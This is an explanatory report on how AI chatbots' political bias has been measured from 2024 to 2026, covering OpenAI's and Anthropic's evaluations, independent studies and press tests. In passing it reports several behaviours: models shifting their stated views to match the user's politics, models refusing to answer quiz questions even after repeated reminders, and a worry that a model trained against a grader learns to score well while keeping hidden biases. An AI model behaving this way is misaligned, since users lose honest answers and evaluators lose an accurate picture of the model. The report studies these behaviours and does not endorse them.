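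OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledged, the figure is low partly because most ChatGPT use isn't political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The share rose to about 10% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If ChatGPT's share were close to 5.75%, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.2% of its political answers showed signs of bias.

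That would still be a very good result, but it depends on the cutoff OpenAI used for "signs of political bias". OpenAI must have used one, since its own reference answers score above zero, but it did not publish it. It also left out answers that rely on web search, which people often need for questions about current politics.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured. One reason may be that people share the worst answers they get. Another is that readers and OpenAI can disagree about what counts as bias. Under the Model Spec, the model should follow the scientific evidence on factual questions, so an answer on climate change could score well with the grader and still seem slanted to a sceptical reader.

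GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, and OpenAI said it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. A model trained this way may learn to score well without losing biases the grader doesn't detect. Outsiders could look for this if they had all the prompts, but OpenAI's post contains only samples and a shortened version of the grader's instructions.

### How Anthropic compares two answers

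Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and comparing the replies, which doesn't require a reference answer. Anthropic has used some form of this method to report on political bias since it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but at first people did much of the work by hand. The automated version has 1,350 pairs of requests, which combine 150 topics with nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories with a political point, assessments of evidence, and questions such as whether the model would support a policy.

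Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health care policies, and another asks for one in favour of the Republicans'. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both essays and decides which is better or whether they are similarly helpful. For essays, it considers the quality of the evidence and how persuasive the writing is. The pair fails if the Democratic essay has three detailed paragraphs and the Republican one is a few bullet points. Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains that a pair passes as even-handed if the grader assigns a probability of more than 50% to "similarly helpful". The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

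Next, the grader rates each essay from 1 to 5 for how much it acknowledges opposing views. A confident essay with no caveats gets a 1, and an essay so full of "however" and "although" that its position is hard to find gets a 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 count towards the score for opposing perspectives. Finally, the grader checks whether the model did what each user asked. An essay that begins with a warning or an apology still counts as compliance, but a reply that declines to write the essay is a refusal. This definition of refusal is narrower than Timoneda's, which also includes answers that take no position.

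The three measures can conflict. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments, but Anthropic considers an answer better if it acknowledges opposing views more. OpenAI is more lenient here and doesn't count a one-sided answer as biased if the user asked for one.

### Results for six models

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from competitors.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | Tested with a system prompt? |
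|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

Gemini, in first place, scored three percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, in fourth, a difference of about 40 of the 1,350 pairs. Anthropic described all four top models as similarly even-handed. Two competitors ranked ahead of Anthropic in its own test, which is somewhat reassuring.

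GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret. Anthropic ran it with little reasoning and no system prompt, but used a system prompt to instruct Claude to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledged that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so ChatGPT users may have had a more even-handed model than the one Anthropic tested. But Gemini came first without a system prompt, so the lack of one does not fully explain GPT-5's result.

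OpenAI had called GPT-5 its least biased model a month earlier. Both companies can be right, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own older models and Anthropic compared it with rivals. The tests also reward different behaviour. A model would do well on Anthropic's main measure if it wrote an excellent partisan essay for anyone who asked, and on OpenAI's if it gave every angry user the same calm overview.

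Anthropic's score is the share of balanced pairs, and the company did not report which side got the better answer in the others. About 460 of Llama 4's pairs were uneven, and its score would be the same whether they favoured liberals, conservatives or neither side consistently.

### Why the graders disagreed about Llama 4

Because a Claude model might favour other Claude models when grading them, Anthropic had two other models grade a sample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of even-handedness judgments and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85% of the time.

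These percentages make the graders look more reliable than they are. Most pairs are even-handed, so two graders that usually answer "similarly helpful" will often agree even if they cannot identify the uneven pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which Anthropic called moderate. The two companies' graders ranked the tested models similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, though across only six models.

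The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic checked the disputed pairs by hand, according to an appendix to its *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed two types of pair that Claude failed. In the first, one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task. It might say only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In the second, both replies gave real help, but one was clearly better argued, supported or organised.

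Claude's stricter grading fits the stated aim of equally good help. But Llama 4's 66% depends more on the choice of grader than the other scores do. A fairly small difference in how two graders read the same instructions was enough to cause their disagreement.

Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, although Meta had claimed a rate below 2%. Both figures may be accurate, because Anthropic often asked for persuasive essays and partisan stories, which models may refuse more readily than questions. Still, users who ask Llama 4 to argue for a political position should expect more refusals than Meta's announcement implied.

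Anthropic did not report how often Llama 4 refused only one side. Meta had put that rate below 1%. Unequal refusals probably do not explain most of Llama 4's low score, because about a third of its pairs were uneven and it refused far less often than that. More likely, it answered both users but gave one of them a better answer.

### How Anthropic trains for even-handedness

Anthropic uses a form of reinforcement learning it calls character training, which rewards Claude for answers that fit traits the company has written in the first person. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss abortion, gun control or immigration without taking sides, though Claude is generally willing to give opinions on other subjects. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, which would be before the election and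 at least a year before OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec.

One trait is that Claude will not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", or content for political advertising. Yet Anthropic's test includes requests for persuasive political essays and counts refusals as a fault. The word "unduly" allows Claude to write some persuasive essays, but Claude has to distinguish a student's exercise from a campaign's propaganda, and a cautious model will refuse some of each.

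By November 2025 Anthropic had also instructed Claude, in the system prompt for its consumer app, not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms and to represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. If asked, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in words that side would accept. Fortune (2025) described this push for neutrality as going "well beyond the typical marketing language". The instructions do not bind business customers using the API, who can give Claude a political stance if they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

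Anthropic says its reason is respect for the user. It says people want to discuss politics without feeling patronised or pressured, and that a model that argues more persuasively for one side makes it harder for them to reach their own judgments. The company also wants people across the political spectrum to trust Claude. It published its prompts and grading instructions because it thinks a shared standard would help the industry.

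The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* presents the work as a response to political pressure, linking it to the Trump administration's demand that chatbots not be "woke", but acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't say this. Its main evidence is a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". Anthropic's sentence continues "alongside more progressive viewpoints", which the article leaves out. If Anthropic's dating is right, work on these traits began a year and a half before Trump's order. Outsiders can't confirm the date of any single trait, because Anthropic regularly revises the traits and published this list only in November 2025.

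The timing of the publication supports The Decoder's account better. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that Anthropic released the test a week before the budget office's deadline for telling agencies how to judge neutrality. The office's December memo listed paired prompts on political topics as something agencies could ask vendors about, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to promote its method when it released the test. Most plausibly, Anthropic was aiming for even-handedness before the pressure began, and the pressure gave it a reason to measure even-handedness more thoroughly and tell people about it.

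### Scores in 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic reported scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, almost the same as the November scores. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of its predecessors and had a refusal rate of 4.7%. By then, Anthropic had made a small change to how its software handled some answers for grading. This slightly shifted the older models' scores, so small differences between announcements mean little.

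The share of answers that acknowledged opposing perspectives changed more, rising from 59.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.8% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic also found that the older model sometimes attached disclaimers to one side's essay but not to the other's. This is a subtle form of bias, because both users get the essay they asked for, but the disclaimers weaken only one of them. Opus 5 did this less often, mainly in tasks that asked the model to argue for a position.

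Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the time, down from 5.1%. The gains came from political humour and requests to convince the user of a position. With the consumer app's prompt, Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models. Because Mythos 5.1 was tested without a system prompt, its result suggests that training, and not only instructions, had made the model more even-handed.

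In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). If Anthropic used the same 1,350 prompt pairs, only about 14 were uneven for each model. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish one good model from another. The prompts have also been public since November 2025, so they may have entered the models' training data, and any company can train on similar pairs.

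The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also ran a small test, using a grader from outside Anthropic. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This only weakly supports Anthropic's score, because a model with a true rate anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s percent could plausibly score 34 out of 36. The site found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in Claude, though it retested only one Claude pair.

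### Equal help and political lean

Anthropic's test reveals little about a chatbot's political default, because most of its prompts tell the model which position to support. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue for abolition whenever someone asks its opinion. The questions about what the model would support come closer to measuring the default, but the grader judges which answer is more helpful, not which side it favours. A model could therefore take the liberal position every time and pass, as long as its answers were equally thorough.

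A chatbot can score highly on Anthropic's test even if its answers lean to one side. Grok 4 scored 96% with xAI's system prompt, although The New York Times had found that xAI's prompts moved many of its answers to the right. xAI may have changed the prompt between the two tests, but the results are compatible either way, because the Times recorded the positions Grok took and Anthropic compared the quality of its help.

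OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring the default because it penalises opinions the model gives as its own. OpenAI found that such opinions are rare in ordinary use. Yet GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty in the Washington Post's test. Both findings could hold if few ChatGPT users ask such direct questions, but the Post's result is a reason not to treat OpenAI's estimate as proof that its models have no political lean.

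Equal treatment is also not always the right standard. Anthropic's grading rewards similar strength of evidence for both sides, so a model may lose points for accurately reporting that one side has much better evidence. Axios similarly observes that models that stuck to the facts appeared biased in some studies. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it, in several ways. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose an approximation, wrote prompts to suit it and graded their own models. Both limited their main tests to American politics. Anthropic also graded only the first reply in a conversation, so its test would miss a model that started agreeing with a user who kept pushing.

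Neither company established a baseline from before the election. All six models in Anthropic's comparison came out in 2025, and OpenAI's oldest was an unspecified version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's prompts are public, so a researcher with access to a Claude model from mid-2024 could make a better comparison by giving the same 1,350 prompt pairs to that model and a current one. The researcher could then count how often each side got the better answer, which the grader already records.

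## Did chatbots' answers move right between 2024 and 2026?

Grok's answers moved right, though not on every subject. Tests of the other large chatbots found either no meaningful change or a small drift to the right, and studies of OpenAI's models conflict on the direction of change.

To measure a change since the election, researchers have to ask a model from before November 2024 and a later one the same questions. This is often impossible afterwards. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that nobody can find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. Companies keep some old models available through an API but eventually withdraw them, and the old consumer app's prompts and filters are usually gone sooner. Researchers therefore depend on old versions that still run or on saved answers.

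### Repeating the 2024 quizzes

Brookings came closest to repeating Rozado's 2024 tests. In 2025 its researchers gave the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz to ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok, along with two chatbots marketed to conservatives. The Pew quiz uses 16 questions to sort people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

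The researchers copied their prompt from Rozado. If a chatbot declined to choose an answer, they repeated the instruction up to five times, and most chatbots chose one after one or two reminders. They asked each question three times, always in a new chat, and entered the most common answer into the quiz.

Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of centre, and Brookings found no evidence that they had become meaningfully more conservative. Nearly all of them stayed neutral when asked in Pew's quiz to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, either giving both parties 50 or not answering.

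Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings took this as a sign that it is hard to adjust a model's politics through training and that the quizzes are limited. The New York Times found that Grok's answers had moved right on economics and left on social issues, which may also have contributed to the mismatch. A model with that split can get quite different results depending on how many questions a quiz has on each.

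Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer, and it was the only chatbot that always added context about the debate. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often, even after several reminders. When it did choose, it sometimes said that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. Brookings suspected that Anthropic had added safeguards, which would fit Anthropic's instruction that Claude should not volunteer political opinions.

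In Anthropic's own test, the same model refused only 3% of requests. This is compatible with Brookings' result because Anthropic mostly asked for work such as persuasive essays, while Brookings asked what the model itself preferred.

Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide little evidence of whether chatbots moved left or right, because a chatbot that won't choose an answer has no quiz score. The finding that mainstream chatbots did not move right is therefore based mainly on ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude. For Claude users, the political default still changed from a left-leaning choice to no choice, which was probably a larger change than a small shift in a quiz score would have been.

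The comparison is also too coarse to rule out small shifts. Brookings tested the consumer products, with whatever system prompts the companies had given them, and used one version of a prompt that Rozado had varied. The researchers acknowledge that taking the most common of three answers hides inconsistency. Röttger and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can move a score by more than two points, so a real shift of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

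### OpenAI's models, version by version

In February 2025, news outlets reported that ChatGPT was moving right, based on *Turning right?*, a paper by researchers at Peking University and Renmin University. The researchers gave the Political Compass test to successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model, according to Euronews (2025). Both models stayed in the libertarian left, but their newer versions scored further right than the older ones. The shift was statistically significant on both economic and social questions, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*.

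OpenAI released all of its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 versions well before the election. If the shift is real, it happened while Joe Biden was president and cannot have been a response to Trump's victory. Euronews ran its report on 12 February, the day OpenAI published its rewritten Model Spec, so readers could easily have connected the two.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison past the election in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They worded each prompt several ways and used dated versions of the models so that unannounced updates could not affect the results. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still showed political biases and produced progressive personality profiles.

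Three of the four models predate the November 2024 election, so only the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 spans it. A trend across all four is therefore weak evidence of a change after the election. Part of the movement could have happened earlier, as it did in the results of *Turning right?*.

The Political Compass gave the opposite result for that step. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the full quiz to three OpenAI models in English and Spanish. Lower scores mean more left-wing answers on economics and more libertarian answers on social questions.

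| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

GPT-5.2 was further left than GPT-4o on the economic axis, by 1.8 points in English and 1.2 in Spanish. It was also more libertarian. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the economic score moved right in English but left in Spanish. Switching GPT-3.5 from English to Spanish moved its score by about one point, nearly as much as the average gap between the three models. Anyone who tests only in English may therefore mistake a quirk of the English quiz for a change in the model's politics.

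Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged each model's results over six roles, so these scores reflect more than the models' defaults. One role was neutral, and the other five were supporters of Argentine political movements, from left-leaning Kirchnerism to the libertarians around President Javier Milei. A newer model that plays some of these roles more convincingly could get a different average even if its default had not changed. Like Rozado, the team also required models to choose an answer.

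A separate set of Political Compass scores points the same way. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes results from Tracking AI, a project that scores many models on the quiz. GPT-5.6 was the furthest left on both axes, and GPT-4o was among the most moderate. In these results, any shift in OpenAI's models after the election was to the left.

The disagreement with Aksoy and colleagues may come from the questionnaires, the roles or the way the models had to answer. None of these studies found that OpenAI's models had moved right of centre. But nobody can yet say with confidence whether a current GPT model is to the left or the right of GPT-4o.

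### Drift from week to week

Weekly testing can show when a model's answers changed, which comparing two versions cannot. *Changing Tunes* (2026) put the same 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted to the right. The drift was small overall, larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version.

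This is the best evidence that mainstream chatbots moved right at all, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Brookings. On a quiz with four possible answers per question, a model's score changes only when it picks a different answer, so a slightly more conservative tone may not change the score. Regular readings of written answers can detect a change that small.

The models also hedged more as the weeks went on, which may explain part of the drift. If a model's answers on the minimum wage start slightly left of centre and later answers contain more qualifications, their average will move right, towards the centre, even if none of the answers takes a conservative position.

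Chatbots' answers also drifted before the election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process, then varied the wording to produce more than 12,000 prompts.

The answers changed gradually in some periods and abruptly in others. Some of the abrupt changes coincided with updates that companies had announced, and others had no known cause. Most changes were mild but appeared across many questions. The team suggested that companies might sometimes have adjusted their safeguards in response to events such as debates, but could not determine what caused particular changes.

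The study cannot show what happened after Trump won, because every model in it came out before July 2024. It does show that chatbots' political answers change even when no new government has taken office. The team published the chatbots' answers, so later researchers have a detailed record from the months just before the election.

Some changes last only days. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of social topics every week. In August 2025 it recorded what may have been a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related subjects. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. A test run only that week would have overstated how often GPT-5 usually refused such questions. Metaxa and Engler say such data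 may reflect company decisions but cannot prove it.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) found similar episodes in consumer chatbots. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At one of its two settings, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8%. Its scores moved towards zero for both Democratic and Republican administrations.

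Nothing in the chat window showed the change, and Anthropic's published system prompt for the model stayed the same. Mistral's scores also became milder after a change to its service, and in that case the shift lasted. Scores were otherwise fairly stable, and they usually differed less between tests of the same chatbot 25 days apart than between different companies' chatbots. A single test can therefore describe a model reasonably well, but it can also happen to be run in an unusual week.

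### Whether both sides get the same treatment

A chatbot may change how evenly it treats the two sides without moving left or right. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for uneven treatment. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, looked for differences in tone and effort that a user is unlikely to notice in a single answer.

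In one example, they gave GPT-5.5 matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. It wrote a critique of Christianity under ten headings, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms, aimed more at governments, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations than at the religion. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

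The full test pairs subjects such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue for and against each subject, and an LLM grader scores the answers on two measures.

For Sentiment Consistency, the grader compares the tone and framing of the two answers in a pair. It uses a list of 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, to rate the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The score is the average rating as a percentage, and a higher score means the two sides get more similar treatment.

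For Helpfulness Consistency, the grader reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The score is the average rating, again expressed as a percentage. Despite its name, the measure does not compare the two answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that gave both sides partial help.

Phan and colleagues use both measures because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. A model that hedges on every subject treats both sides alike but helps neither, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks is helpful but may use slanted language for whichever side it is arguing.

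The team also tested older models, so results can be compared across the election. For OpenAI, the average of the two measures was 40.4% for GPT-4o, 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. The first increase is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors. But GPT-5.2 lost almost all of that gain, and GPT-5.5 recovered about two thirds of the loss.

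The answers did not move steadily in any direction. The changes are also hard to match to anything OpenAI announced, since the company listed no change to its political rules between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The way the models handled politics seems to have changed considerably while the written rules stayed the same, perhaps as a side effect of training for other purposes.

Like Anthropic's even-handedness score, the figures don't show which side a chatbot treated better, so they can't show a move to the right. Averaging the two measures also hides the gap between them. GPT-5.5's 57.2% is the average of 76.3% for helpfulness and 38.0% for sentiment, so a model can raise its average just by hedging less.

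GPT-5.5 graded the published results, including its own. Phan and colleagues found that other graders ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of grader probably did not determine which models scored best. But graders differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Grok's average score fell from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest of the commercial models in the main comparison, to 48.4% for Grok 4.3, the lowest. Its Sentiment Consistency score fell from 47.4% to 25.2%. The comparison is imperfect because Grok 4.1 Fast is a quicker, cheaper kind of model. The scores also do not show which political side the models favored.

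### Grok's answers to liberals and conservatives

Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, provides some evidence on direction. Most tests ask questions as an anonymous user, but people often reveal their politics in conversation. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six models in which a scripted user first disclosed a randomly assigned view. The rest of the script was the same, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the disclosed view.

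In the abortion conversations, the user was strongly or moderately liberal, undecided, or moderately or strongly conservative. After making this clear over seven messages, the user asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations covered Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of model, topic and user, including some in which the user revealed nothing.

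Two LLM graders first decided whether each answer took a position. If it did, they scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), so higher scores are more liberal. Answers that gave both sides without choosing one counted as refusals.

The models handled the abortion question very differently. GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time and adjusted it to the user, with averages ranging from 8.4 for liberals to 4.8 for strong conservatives. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but refused almost everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused about 85% of the time. When it did answer, it averaged about 4 for strong liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives.

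All six models adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so even those that held back on abortion could go along with a user. Grok adapted more widely than the others. When the user in the abortion conversations later asked about gun control, which had not come up before, only Grok's answers followed the user's politics. On a climate change scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok averaged 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user and 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic.

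Timoneda ran the abortion script with Grok 3 in February 2026 and saved the conversations, so that model could be compared with Grok 4.3 in July. The table gives average scores on the same scale. The first three rows include only answers that took a position.

| User | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 4.7, then 4.6 and 3.9 when pressed |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
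| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |
| All users, with refusals scored as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 gave strong liberals the answer that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and gave conservatives the opposite answer. Grok 4.3 still gave conservatives answers that matched their views, but it gave liberals an answer slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint.

The overall average barely reflects this, falling by only 0.38 points on a scale of 10, a slight move towards restriction. Both models refused most of the time, and every refusal scored as 5 pulls the average towards the middle. Grok 3's answers to liberals and conservatives also largely cancelled each other out. The averages alone would make both models look centrist and suggest that little had changed.

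The two models also differed in which users they answered. Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user pressed a second time, and then it mostly answered liberals, including 68% of moderate liberals. By the second press, Grok 4.3 was answering 62% of moderate conservatives. The clearest move to the right was in Grok 4.3's answers to liberals. With moderate conservatives, it was less opposed to abortion than Grok 3 had been, so not every change was a move to the right.

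The comparison has several weaknesses. Timoneda registered the main experiment in advance, but the Grok 3 conversations came earlier and were not part of that plan. Only one grader, GPT-5.5, scored both sets, and some averages rest on very few answers. The comparison covers a single issue, and no one can repeat it because Grok 3 is no longer available. xAI released both models after the election, so the results show a change between two later versions of Grok, not a change since 2024.

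In 2025, The New York Times found that the slant in Grok's answers came largely from xAI's system prompts. Timoneda later tested Grok 4.3 through the API, where xAI's consumer prompt would not normally apply, and it still gave conservative answers on abortion. By mid-2026, some of Grok's slant was therefore probably in the model itself, and changing a few lines of its prompt would not necessarily remove it.

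## How do chatbots answer political questions in 2026, and why do tests disagree?

How neutral a chatbot looked in 2026 depended heavily on who tested it. The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers of the six models it tested, while researchers in Sweden found an OpenAI model the most balanced of six. Google's model came first in the Post's test and last in another. Much of the disagreement arose because the testers asked for different kinds of answers and scored them differently.

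### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, Schaul put 30 political questions to six models through their APIs. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words and asked for ninth-grade language. A reporter read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

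| Model | Company | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

With 30 questions, each answer counts for about three percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by only one answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care, and it gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. It also argued for overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, while Gemini and Claude gave both sides.

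Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Its answer on transgender rights was purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder took as a sign of deliberate intervention. One answer is weak evidence of intervention, though xAI's record makes it plausible. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

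The Post also asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable, so chance does not explain the ranking.

OpenAI replied that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and could not replicate the findings. Google said it designs Gemini to give balanced responses and could not reproduce the few one-sided answers. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally, and objected that most people don't use its products this way, since Claude normally has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reports an independent rerun that used the Post's exact instructions and got similar results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have tested under different conditions.

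### What Americans thought of the answers

The Post took its questions from a 2025 study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, in which Americans compared pairs of anonymous model answers and rated their slant. The raters made 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as large as in Google's. In a later round in the summer of 2025, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models.

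People also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher marks than Democrats did, and the reverse held for Democratic-slanted answers. But Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest marks to answers without a slant. Most people seem to prefer a neutral answer to one that takes their own side. This preference may be weaker than it looks, because readers are probably less likely to notice a slant they agree with. What people rate highly in a survey can also differ from what they choose to use.

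OpenAI responded to the study by describing its efforts at neutrality. The researchers replied that they were measuring how users perceive the models, regardless of what the companies intend, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

The two tests used the same questions but produced different results for DeepSeek. In 2025, people could not distinguish its models from neutral on average, yet in 2026 the Post ranked V4 Pro second for one-sided answers. DeepSeek had released a new model by then, but the Post had also asked for shorter answers and scored them by the arguments they contained rather than the impression they made on readers. The comparison therefore can't show that DeepSeek moved left.

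### How Google arrived at both sides

Google once preferred to say little about elections, and in late 2023 it announced "a responsible and cautious approach" to election topics (quoted in Cen and colleagues). *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a study in which Gemini's refusal rate reached 79% during the 2024 European elections. But Cen and colleagues found that Gemini models were less likely than Claude or GPT models to refuse to compare the US presidential candidates that year, so Google may have applied its limits unevenly.

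Gemini could also be noncommittal when it did answer. In February 2024, a user asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but Hall uses it to show what can go wrong when a company puts neutrality above everything else.

By June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was giving both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post. It often avoids choosing between them. When Barmettler gave it short German summaries of Swiss referendums and demanded a yes or no, it refused 98% of the time. With the full official text, including arguments for and against, it refused only 13% of the time, so a longer prompt can be enough to make it choose.

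The clearest example of how giving both sides can mislead readers is Gemini's answer to whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy. A reader given one argument on each side could easily conclude that wars of conquest are an ordinary subject of policy debate. Yet the Post counted this answer towards Gemini's balance and scored the other models' objections to conquest as left-leaning.

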